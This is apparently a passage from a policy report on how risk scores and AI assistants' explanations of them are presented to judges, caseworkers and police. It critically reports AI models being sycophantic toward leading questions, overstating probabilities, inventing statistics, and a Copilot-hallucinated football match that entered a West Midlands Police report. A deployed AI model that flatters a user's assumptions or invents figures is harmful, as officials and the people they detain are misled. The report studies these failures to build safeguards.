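A threshold helps a judge only if the judge has the right percentage to compare with it. A printed report always gives the same words and numbers for the same score. But officials can also ask a chatbot about a person, or read a case assistant's summary of the score. Some already use chatbots in their cases. *Street-Level AI* (2025) cites a news report from Victoria, Australia, about an AI ban ordered after a child protection worker used ChatGPT in a court case.

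Chatbots run on large language models, which generate text by predicting a likely continuation of a prompt. *Judge AI* (2026), a study of language models as judges, contrasts language models with a bail model that uses a fixed calculation to turn a criminal history into a forecast. A language model may use a different comparison group for each question, or label the same risk "elevated" in one answer and "low" in another. It may also give a percentage that no validation study supports.

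### Two true answers

Suppose a judge asks an assistant about a defendant who has the violence flag from the 1,000-person example. The answer could be:

> This defendant is flagged as high risk for violence. Flagged people are more than five times as likely as unflagged people to be rearrested for a violent offense. The flag is also selective, since nine in ten people with no violent rearrest are not flagged.

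Every sentence is true, but a judge could easily conclude that the defendant will probably be violent. "Nine in ten" is especially misleading, because it sounds like the chance that this flag is right. Someone who checked the answer sentence by sentence would find no error. A better answer uses the same data:

> Of 1,000 people released, 109 had this flag. Police rearrested 12 of those 109 for a violent offense before their cases ended, and the other 97 had no violent rearrest. Of the 891 people without the flag, 18 had a violent rearrest. These figures don't reflect anything else in this defendant's file.

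### Whether models use base rates

Early tests of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave conflicting results on whether it used base rates. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected them about as often as people do. PsyPost's *artificial intelligence exhibits human like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes a test with a medical screening problem in which the model hardly neglected base rates. Screening problems are common in textbooks, so the model may have learned the method from many worked examples.

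In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested two later models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a less familiar problem. A man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again. It also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could calculate what its second answer should have been under Bayes' rule. Over 420 sessions per model, the models' second answers were close to the calculated ones, about as close as people's were.

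The order of the questions still affected Claude's answers. It gave a final answer of 100 percent in all 210 sessions where it had to estimate the surgery rates first, but its median answer was 95 percent when those questions came last. Both models also rated a hypothetical person who reasoned from the base rate as less competent and less moral, and they judged that person more harshly than human participants did. An assistant could therefore use a base rate correctly and still criticize a caseworker for doing the same, at least where the base rate concerns men and women.

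Legal tasks give less reason for confidence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict after hearing from a simulated prosecution or defense. The larger models' beliefs matched Bayes' rule moderately well, but every model departed from the rule, even when told to follow it.

A model's explanation also needs to rest on facts that predict the event in the place concerned. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to estimate which defendants in a sentencing trial were most likely to reoffend. Its explanations relied mainly on past arrests and convictions. In this trial, a person's record did not predict reoffending, and the model's estimates added nothing to the data the researchers already had. A judge would have had no reason to doubt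 the explanations, because relying on a person's record is sensible in general.

### Percentages from a model

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models produce risk scores without any local data to learn from. They gave four models descriptions of cases from 31 datasets in areas such as medicine and finance. GPT-4o-mini often ranked cases reasonably well, with a median AUC of 0.72, about the same as Static-99R.

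Its percentages were much worse. In the median dataset they were off by an average of 24 points, while a small Llama model's were off by 17. In many datasets nearly all the estimates were too high, or nearly all were too low. A tool borrowed from another county can fail in the same way, but an agency can at least look up that tool's original base rate. The study did not analyze rare events separately, and for those an error of 17 points would be several times the true risk.

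Tests on news and sports forecasts are less relevant to courts, and their results conflict. Many use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering "50 percent" every time scores 0.25. On 300 questions from a prediction market, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, according to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for the best human forecasters on similar questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a finding that leading models mostly did worse than someone who just stated the base rate. But every model selected for *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) was better calibrated than the market on 1,367 events, 76 percent of which were sports.

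A good Brier score would prove little about violent rearrest anyway. Suppose a model gives every defendant a 20 percent risk when the base rate is 3 percent. Its score is:

0.03 × (1 − 0.20)² + 0.97 × (0 − 0.20)² = 0.058

That score looks far better than the best human forecasters' 0.15, though the model has exaggerated the risk almost sevenfold. Someone who gave everyone the base rate of 3 percent would score 0.029. An agency testing an assistant therefore needs to compare its score with the score from using the base rate alone.

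*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a language model with intensive-care specialists in predicting a serious complication of bleeding around the brain. The model's estimates were slightly too high in the later phases. It rated fewer patients "low risk" than the specialists did, so it falsely reassured doctors less often about patients who developed the complication but raised more unnecessary concern about those who did not. It was no better than the specialists at telling the two groups apart. Extra caution may be worthwhile when it leads doctors to watch a patient closely, but in a bail court it could lead a judge to keep a defendant in jail.

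The way a user asks for a forecast can also change it. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that two Claude Sonnet models, when asked for a narrative instead of a direct forecast, gave about a 50 percent chance to events that happened 80 percent of the time. A case summary is also a narrative, so testing a model with direct questions may not show how accurate the percentages in its summaries are.

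Stronger models at least seem to make decisions consistent with the probabilities they give. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including screening for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision given a threshold, the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error, or the odds of a bet. The most capable models' probabilities predicted their decisions well, while weaker models' probabilities did so less well. So if a strong model gives a 30 percent risk and recommends detention, the recommendation probably follows from that estimate, though the estimate itself may be wrong.

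### What "likely" means to models and readers

An assistant may write "likely" or "possible" instead of giving the percentage. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares the numbers that 19 models assigned to 11 such expressions, on a scale from 0 to 100, with averages from 20 studies of people. Models and people ranked the expressions in the same order, but the models' numbers were generally higher, except for "impossible," "even chance" and "certain." The gap was widest for "possible," which the models put at about 51 percent and people at 37 percent.

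In court, a model would usually translate the other way, from a number to a word. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities and had them choose from seven phrases between "exceptionally unlikely" and "virtually certain." All nine tended to overstate the likelihood. GPT-5.4's choices differed from expert usage by 8 points on average and were the same every time. Most of the other models, many of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points. Giving them the exact probability didn't help, so the mistake was in choosing the word.

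Even GPT-5.4 was bad at describing how certain a prediction was. All the models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain," whether the evidence behind the prediction was equivalent to 50 cases or 950. A judge could therefore read much the same words about a rate based on a few dozen people and one based on many hundreds.

The study did not include human readers, who add errors of their own. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several older studies and finds that people take "very likely" to mean about 85 percent and "not likely" about 21 percent. If an assistant describes the 11 percent risk as "not likely," an average reader may assume a risk about twice as high. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people also take the same word to mean a lower probability when the event is rarer and a higher one when its consequences are worse. Violent rearrest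 is both rare and serious, so it is hard to predict which way a judge would err.

### Longer answers, more confident readers

In several experiments, a model's explanation made people more confident without making them much more accurate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a study in which 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. After they read the model's explanation of its first answer, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Petridis and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and others in which longer explanations raised users' confidence whether or not the answer was right.

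Showing how confident the model is doesn't seem to solve this. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answer made participants 5.6 to 7 percentage points more accurate, but it also widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy by 4.2 points. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, the gap widened by 7.6 points instead of 4.2, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

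*LLM4Trust* (2026), a smaller study, had a better result. When its 20 volunteers were given a model's explanations, they became 29 percent more accurate at judging whom to trust and 25 percent more confident, so their extra confidence was largely justified. Explanations can evidently help when they contain reasoning that readers need and can check.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied an arrangement much like an assistant explaining a risk score, in which one program forecast a household's electricity use and a language model explained the forecast. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and they made it harder to spot forecasts based on abnormal data. Text with no useful content also raised confidence. The readers in this study were language models, so the results are only weak evidence of how people would respond.

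None of these experiments tested judges, caseworkers or police officers. Professionals might be more skeptical than volunteers, though a judge with five minutes for a hearing has little time to check an explanation.

### When an officer asks a leading question

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. An officer who types "Why is this man dangerous?" assumes that he is. Even a model that isn't sycophantic may list every alarming fact in the file and leave out that 97 of 109 people with the flag had no violent rearrest.

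*BASIL* (2025) proposes using Bayesian reasoning to assess sycophancy. By Bayes' rule, an officer's opinion should change the probability only if it contains new evidence. Suppose an assistant puts a flagged man's risk at 11 percent when the question is neutral, and at 30 percent when the officer adds, "I'm sure he'll hurt someone." The odds have risen from 0.124 to 0.429, a factor of about 3.5. The assistant has given the officer's hunch almost as much weight as the flag, which has a likelihood ratio of 4.

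No published experiment seems to have measured how often this happens when officials ask about real or simulated suspects. The persuasion study found that large models could imitate motivated reasoning, or favoring a preferred conclusion, when researchers described it to them. This shows that models can reason this way, but not that they do so in response to a leading question, which is much subtler than an explicit instruction.

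A British police force has shown how a chatbot's mistake can get into official advice. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on November 6, 2025. On October 16, after a police briefing, the city's safety advisory group advised giving no tickets to Maccabi fans. After heavy criticism of the advice, the group's chair asked the police for their evidence in writing. The police report of October 24 mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

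An interviewee traced the invented match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told inspectors and MPs that the force hadn't used AI for the report. *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (The Guardian, 2026) reports that he later apologized to MPs and acknowledged that the error "arose as a result of a use of Microsoft Copilot."

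Copilot did not cause the ban on its own. The group gave its advice eight days before the false report came, although it intended to use the report to consider the matter afresh. Cooke thinks the report's inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) nevertheless attributes the ban to the false report, in a summary labeled as AI-generated.

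Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report, of which only the West Ham match is attributed to Copilot. The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river in Amsterdam, but Dutch police said one Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes, influenced the police's assessment.

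Cooke doesn't say what anyone asked Copilot, so the case isn't evidence of sycophancy. But the police did neglect a base rate. They needed to know how many of Maccabi's recent away matches had led to serious disorder. They gathered some information about other matches, but seem to have spoken only to the Dutch police, about a match that had gone badly, and not to forces that had hosted the club more recently.

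### "Out of how many?"

Unlike a printed score, a language model can answer a judge who asks, "Out of how many?" and explain why most of the flags are false alarms. In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025), researchers asked two chatbots to solve a probability puzzle using natural frequencies. ChatGPT solved it with Bayes' rule and then again with counts out of 1,000 cases. Gemini also reached the right conclusion, but by a faulty argument that only partly used counts.

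Models can also give much better percentages when they have data on comparable cases. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models used other AI agents' success rates to estimate how often an agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks. Their calibration errors were 1.6 to 4.1 points, compared with the 17 and 24 points that Ren and colleagues found without such data. The tasks and models also differed, so the data may not explain the whole improvement. Still, an assistant with a county's validation table could copy the counts instead of estimating them.

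A language model could also use information that a score leaves out. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that language models could pick out useful context from child welfare case notes. But it warns that tools must not misclassify rare, severe cases of abuse. It also warns that models need up-to-date goals for each family, because caseworkers' priorities change before the written plans do.

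All this depends on the official asking "Out of how many?", and an official who knows to ask that is already less likely to neglect the base rate. An assistant would help more officials if it gave the counts without being asked. If the agency hasn't supplied any counts, the assistant should say so rather than invent them, because a judge can't easily tell an invented "12 of 109" from a measured one.

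## What a presentation standard should require

A judge has no measured rate to work with if a chatbot invents "12 of 109" or a printed report shows only the words "high risk." Courts and legislatures have begun to regulate what officials learn about risk scores, but most of their rules require warnings, studies or explanations and don't require the rate itself.

### What existing rules require

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Eric Loomis's sentence but restricted how judges can use COMPAS. In its opinion, which FindLaw publishes in full, the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges also have to give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. A presentence report with COMPAS scores must list the limits on their use and warn the judge that:

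- Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors
- the scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk
- the comparison group is national, nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin, and risk tools need constant monitoring as populations change
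- the tool's purpose was to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing

None of the five warnings contains a number. A judge who has read them all still doesn't know whether 20 or 60 of every 100 people with a high score reoffend, and so can't tell how far to discount the score. One justice wrote in a concurring opinion that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works, but that few answers were available. The court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

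The court wanted the warnings updated as new data appeared, so its opinion would allow them to include a reoffending rate. A Wisconsin validation study would let officials replace the warning about the national sample with the reoffending rate at each score.

California already requires publication of some of the right numbers, but not on the report the judge sees. SB 36 (California Legislature, *California 2019 SB36 Chaptered*, 2019) makes pretrial agencies validate their tools at least every three years, using their own recent data or, if they have none, data from a similar part of the state. Agencies must also publish their validation studies and how they calculate the scores. Every year the state's Judicial Council must publish, for each risk level, the share of released people who came to court and the share who faced no new charge.

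Those shares are absolute risks, expressed as success rates. But the law covers new offenses in general and doesn't require a separate rate for violent ones, which are rarer. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* gives July 1, 2021 as the deadline for agencies to complete their first validations, six months later than the date in the bill. A California court could now copy the published rates onto its reports, but the law doesn't require it to.

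The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), voluntary guidance from a US think tank, classifies any system that influences a stop, arrest, detention or sentence as "substantial risk." Under the framework, an agency should have such a system validated by independent experts and pilot it for at least six months before fully deploying it, then reassess it every year.

An agency could follow all this advice and still show a judge only a "high risk" flag, because the framework doesn't call for a base rate or an absolute risk. Its template for pilots suggests accuracy rates as one measure of success, but when the event is rare, a tool that flagged nobody would have a very high accuracy rate.

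The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring that officials understand a score. Its *Article 13* requires developers of "high-risk" systems to give agencies instructions that state the system's accuracy, how the developer measured it and, where applicable, information that helps agencies interpret the output. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. At least two people must confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, before anyone acts on it, but governments can exempt police and border agencies from this rule.

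A lawyer could argue that nobody can correctly interpret a violence flag without knowing how often it is right. But neither article mentions a base rate or an absolute risk, and a developer might try to satisfy Article 13 by reporting an AUC.

These duties don't apply yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems in a list of areas, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Arthur Cox's summary of the list includes law enforcement, the administration of justice and access to essential services, but not child protection. FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives a final deadline of August 2, 2030 for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use.

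| Rule | Who must follow it | Must the official see a base rate or an absolute risk? |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* warnings | Wisconsin courts, for presentence reports with COMPAS scores | No |
| SB 36 | California pretrial agencies and the Judicial Council | No, but the public gets yearly success rates by risk level |
| Council on Criminal Justice framework | Nobody, since it is voluntary | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Developers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Not explicitly |

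### A model display

The display below includes the missing numbers for a person with the violence flag in the 1,000-person example. The county and dates are invented.

| Field | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Event and period | A new arrest for a violent offense between release and the end of the case |
| Local base rate | 30 of 1,000 released people (3 in 100). Example County, releases in 2024. Source: county validation study, 2026 |
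| Risk with this flag | 12 of 109 people had a violent rearrest (11 in 100). Without the flag, 18 of 891 did (2 in 100) |
| Flagged people without the event | 97 of 109 had no violent rearrest (89 in 100) |
| Uncertainty | The true rate for people with this flag could be anywhere from 6 to 18 in 100 |
| What the score leaves out | Threats, plans, work, housing, treatment and health. The counts leave out people whom judges detained |
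| What detention would change | Nobody has measured how many violent rearrests detention prevents here. If it prevented all of them, the court would hold 9 flagged people to prevent one. If it prevented half, the court would hold 18 |

The base rate should cover the same event, group and period as the risk beside it, or the judge will compare numbers that measure different things. It should also be dated so the judge can see when it may be too old. Three years, the period California uses, is a reasonable maximum age, but an agency should measure the rate again sooner after a change such as bail reform. A county that borrows its rates from elsewhere should name the place and state any adjustment it made.

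The last field will usually read "unknown." That is still useful, because a judge might otherwise assume that detention prevents everything the score predicts. Some courts could enter a number instead. Dane County, for example, could print the estimate that cash bail keeps only about 5 percent of defendants from missing court or offending.

No label, rank or ratio should appear without the absolute risk beside it, in type at least as large. "High risk for violence" would become "High risk for violence: 11 in 100." The type size matters because the Colorado teams seem to have discussed only the large score, not the removal rate in the corner. If an agency doesn't know the absolute risk for a label, it should leave out the label.

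Pollanen recommends reporting a tool's performance separately for each demographic group. Agencies should put those figures in the published validation study, where lawyers and researchers can check whether the flag is weaker evidence for some groups. They should leave the figures off an individual's report, because a rate for the person's race would encourage the judge to treat race as evidence of danger.

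Officials outside the courts need the display to show different events, and police officers may have time to read only one line. The examples below use published figures where they exist.

| Official and prompt | First line of the display |
|---|---|
| California caseworker, "very high" risk family | Within 18 months, 49 of 100 such families have a new investigation, 23 have confirmed maltreatment and 13 have a child removed |
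| London officer, facial recognition alert | Of 100 alerts in 2025, about 99 identified the right person and 47 led to an arrest |
| Texas deputy, tip about a driving pattern | Nobody has published how often searches after these tips find anything illegal |

### How well each field is supported

Researchers have tested some of these fields with people who work in courts, others only with lay people, and the rest not at all.

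| Field | Who took part in tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event and period | Lay people | A percentage improved former jurors' estimates only for the periods the expert had stated |
| Local base rate | Nobody, so it rests on argument | In related experiments, students gave a stated base rate too little weight, and extra explanation of base rates didn't help former jurors |
| Risk with this flag | Officials | Printed rates moved court staff's estimates part of the way. Choosing between percentages and frequencies made no detectable difference to release recommendations |
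| Flagged people without the event | Officials | Success and failure rates led to similar recommendations, although lay people reacted to the wording |
| Uncertainty | Officials | A range made no difference to release decisions, but the risks were 30 to 50 percent |
| What the score leaves out | Nobody, so it rests on argument | Allegheny County's experience suggests that workers can catch a wrong score if they see other records |
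| What the action would change | Nobody, so it rests on argument | None |
| A number beside every label | Lay people | Online participants' estimates fell from 48 to 26 percent after they saw both, but the true rate was 7 to 9 percent |

A field that has been tested with officials did not necessarily pass. The field with the best evidence is the absolute risk, and even there, court staff in Pennsylvania revised fewer than half of their estimates. No study of success and failure rates showed officials both rates at once, as the display does, and nobody has tested the whole display.

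Agencies should still include the untested fields because the decision requires them, but they should not claim that the fields will improve it. A judge who doesn't know what detention would prevent can't sensibly compare an 11 percent risk with any threshold.

### Pollanen's warning box

Pollanen proposes a shorter remedy, a box of "statistical context" on any report with a violence flag. It begins, "This 'High Violence Risk' flag does NOT mean the defendant will be violent." The box then explains that at a base rate of about 3 percent and a likelihood ratio of about 4, the flag is right about 1 time in 9, so a court would detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offense. It ends by noting that this 11 percent chance is well below "more likely than not."

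This is much better than the Wisconsin warnings, because a judge can tell from it how far to discount the flag. But the judge may discount it too far, because the box omits that only 2 in 100 people without the flag are rearrested for a violent offense. Someone who reads that a flag is wrong eight times in nine could easily conclude that it is worthless, although flagged people have more than five times the risk of the others.

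How much harm ignoring the flag would do depends on the decision. If an 11 percent risk is too low to justify jail, a judge who ignores the flag in a detention hearing loses little. But the same judge may also be deciding who gets close supervision or an order to stay away from a victim, where a fivefold difference in risk is relevant. A judge who ignores the flag will also rely more on the charge and the lawyers' arguments, which come with no warning about how often they are misleading.

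No published study seems to have tested the box, so nobody knows how judges would react to it. Leaving out the warning has a similar danger, since Raji and Liu's model suggests that judges who expect the flag to be right may stop trusting it once they see its false alarms.

The figures in the box are general estimates for current tools, so a county should replace them with its own. The county should also write "11 in 100" instead of "1 in 9," and add that the figure of nine people detained assumes that detention prevents every offense.

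The comparison with "more likely than not" should go too, because a judge who reads it on an official form may well think that the law requires a risk above 50 percent. If a legislature has set a threshold for detention, the form can print that instead. A corrected box could be as short as this:

> Of 100 people with this flag, about 11 are rearrested for a violent offense before their case ends and 89 are not. Of 100 people without the flag, about 2 are rearrested for a violent offense.

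### Testing whether officials understand it

An agency can't assume that officials will read a display correctly because its designers do. In the survey of juvenile court staff, 123 of 530 volunteers failed a question about the risk level they had just read. Before an agency uses a display, it should try it on the judges, caseworkers or officers who will depend on it, with questions such as:

- Of 100 people with this flag, how many will have a violent rearrest before their case ends?
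- Of 100 people without the flag, how many will?
- What relevant facts does the score leave out?

The test should take place under realistic conditions, so a bail judge should have only a few minutes to read the score and the rest of the file. Some participants should see a risk of 11 in 100 and others a different risk, such as 44 in 100. If both groups make the same decisions, they aren't using the number, even if they understood it.

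The pass mark is a matter of judgment. An agency might require four out of five officials to answer within a few points of the printed rate. If 40 of 50 participants answered correctly, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 66 to 90 percent, so a small agency might want to run a joint test with neighboring agencies. Such a test takes less time because researchers don't have to wait to see who reoffends. The pilot that the Council on Criminal Justice recommends would be a good time to run it.

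### Telling officials what happened

Officials could also learn base rates from experience if agencies told them how their cases turned out, but one judge's own cases are a poor guide. Suppose a judge releases ten flagged people, each with an 11 percent chance of a violent rearrest. There is a 31 percent chance that none of them is rearrested for a violent crime and a 9 percent chance that three or more are. A judge who saw no violent rearrests might decide that the flag is meaningless, and a judge who saw three might start detaining everyone who has it, although both results are consistent with an 11 percent risk.

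Courts should therefore pool the results and send every judge the same counts, such as "Last year this court released 240 people with the flag, and 26 had a violent rearrest." The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to record each time an official overrides a system, and why. If an agency also records outcomes, it can check whether flagged people whom judges released against the tool's advice did better than other flagged people who were released.

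Police can give feedback more easily than courts, because a search shows immediately whether the suspicion was right. An agency that sends tips to local officers should get a result back for every stop, including those where officers find nothing.

### Access for the person scored

The person being scored should get the same page as the official, early enough to challenge it. In *Loomis*, the court relied partly on the defendant having the same copy of the risk assessment as the judge. It included 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the number of earlier arrests, which he could check for accuracy.

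He couldn't check how COMPAS turned those answers into a score, or how often people with his score reoffended. To check these things, a defendant needs a lawyer and a published validation study. SB 36 gives Californians access to the scoring and the studies, so a defense lawyer there can find out whether "high risk" means 10 in 100 or 50 in 100.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but it doesn't mention the system's error rate. It is also unclear when the right begins. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the delay to 2027 covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The right is in another chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the delayed sections include the rules for classifying them.

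Access matters most where officials now give none, as in "whisper stops", where drivers usually don't learn that anyone flagged them. Police may have good reason not to reveal an investigation at the roadside, but that reason is much weaker once they have searched the car and found nothing.

### When to withhold a flag

Some flags are wrong so often that courts shouldn't use them to detain people, even if the numbers are presented clearly. Pollanen recommends that courts not use a "high risk for violence" label to support high-confidence detention decisions if its positive predictive value is below 20 percent. The flag in the 1,000-person example falls below that threshold, with a positive predictive value of 11 percent. If courts keep such a label, Pollanen would require them to disclose the uncertainty.

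Pollanen doesn't explain why the limit should be 20 percent. Under the threshold formula, that limit suits someone who thinks detaining a person who would be violent does four times as much good as detaining a harmless person does harm. At a base rate of 3 percent, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 8 to reach the limit. A flag with a ratio of 4 reaches it only if the base rate is about 6 percent or more.

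An agency could also satisfy the limit without making its flag more useful. It could start counting minor scuffles as violence, which would raise both the base rate and the share of correct flags. Or it could raise the cutoff. With the stricter cutoff described earlier for the 1,000-person example, 3 of 13 flags are correct, or 23 percent, which is enough to pass. But with so few people flagged, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 54 percent. The rule should therefore fix the definition of the event in advance and set a minimum number of flagged people.

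The limit should depend on what officials do with the flag. Pretrial staff could still use a flag that is right 11 percent of the time to decide whom to offer help with housing or treatment, because a false alarm there does little harm. If a legislature has chosen a risk threshold for detention, it should use the same number as the limit for flags in detention hearings.

### Too much to read, too exact, or no use

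A judge with five minutes for a hearing may not read seven fields, so the display should open with the two sentences from the corrected box and put the rest underneath. Agencies can also remove the bar chart of tenths and the AUC, which a judge who has the absolute risk doesn't need, and move the facts behind the score to a second page for the lawyers.

The counts and the range show how uncertain a rate of "11 in 100" is when it is based on 109 people, and whole numbers help keep it from looking too exact. A label such as "high risk" is no more certain than the rate, because the agency used the same data to decide who gets the label. If a group is too small for a meaningful rate, the agency can combine neighboring scores until the group is large enough. If the combined group is still too small, the agency also has too little evidence for a label.

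In the experiments with court staff, format rarely made a detectable difference to their decisions. But most of those experiments didn't test replacing a bare label, and the study of 403 judges, which did, could easily have missed a modest effect.

Even if the display never changed a judge's mind, it would help other people in ways that the label "high risk" cannot. A defense lawyer could argue from the 11 percent, an appeals court could review a decision that relied on it, and the public could see how many harmless people a detention policy affects.

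The null results are still a good reason not to promise that the display will reduce detention. It could even increase detention, since seeing risk scores made people more sensitive to risk in Green and Chen's experiment. A court that adopts the display should compare its detention rates before and after, separately for people with and without the flag.

### Advice in prose

A language model that explains a score can follow the same standard, but the agency has to enforce it on text that changes with every question. These rules would cover most of the display:

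1. The answer begins with the absolute risk for people with this score, the risk for people without the flag, the event and the period.
2. Every number comes from the agency's validation table.
3. Words such as "likely," "elevated" or "high risk" appear only in a sentence that also gives the number.
4. If the table has no figure for the question, the answer explains that and doesn't offer an estimate.
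5. Facts from the person's file appear separately from the statistics, with a note on whether the score already includes them.

The safest way to follow the second rule is to keep the model from handling the numbers. Ordinary software can look up the person's score and insert the display, and the model can write the text around it. The software can also block any answer that contains "high risk" without a rate.

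The fourth rule will often apply, because officials ask about events that nobody has counted. Suppose a judge asks whether a flagged defendant will attack his former partner if released. An answer that follows the rules could be:

> The county has no figures on attacks against former partners. Of 109 people with this flag, 12 had a new arrest for a violent offense of any kind before their case ended, as did 18 of 891 people without it. The police report describes a threat he made to her on March 3. The score doesn't take that threat into account.

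The judge can then decide how much the threat adds to the risk instead of guessing what the flag means. The judge also learns from the last sentence that the 11 percent doesn't reflect the threat. If the file had mentioned an earlier conviction instead, the score would probably have included it already, and a judge who raised the estimate because of it would be counting it twice.

Agencies should test an assistant by asking about the same case in neutral, alarmed and reassuring words. The numbers it gives and the facts it selects from the file should be identical each time. The comprehension test should use the assistant's real answers, because a model's explanations tend to make readers more confident without making them much more accurate.

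Many officials will use an ordinary chatbot that no agency has tested. The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to write a policy for such tools, and says they might prohibit uses such as making recommendations about a person's liberty. It also advises against entering case details into an outside system unless the agency has formally reviewed how the provider handles data. A chatbot without the county's validation table can't follow the standard's second rule, so officials shouldn't ask it how dangerous someone is.

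The agency should save each question and answer and give them to the person concerned, since a leading question may have shaped the advice. It should also repeat its tests whenever the developer updates the model. Unlike the wording of a printed form, a model's answers can change without anyone at the agency changing anything, and a new version could start leaving out the 97 people who had no violent rearrest.
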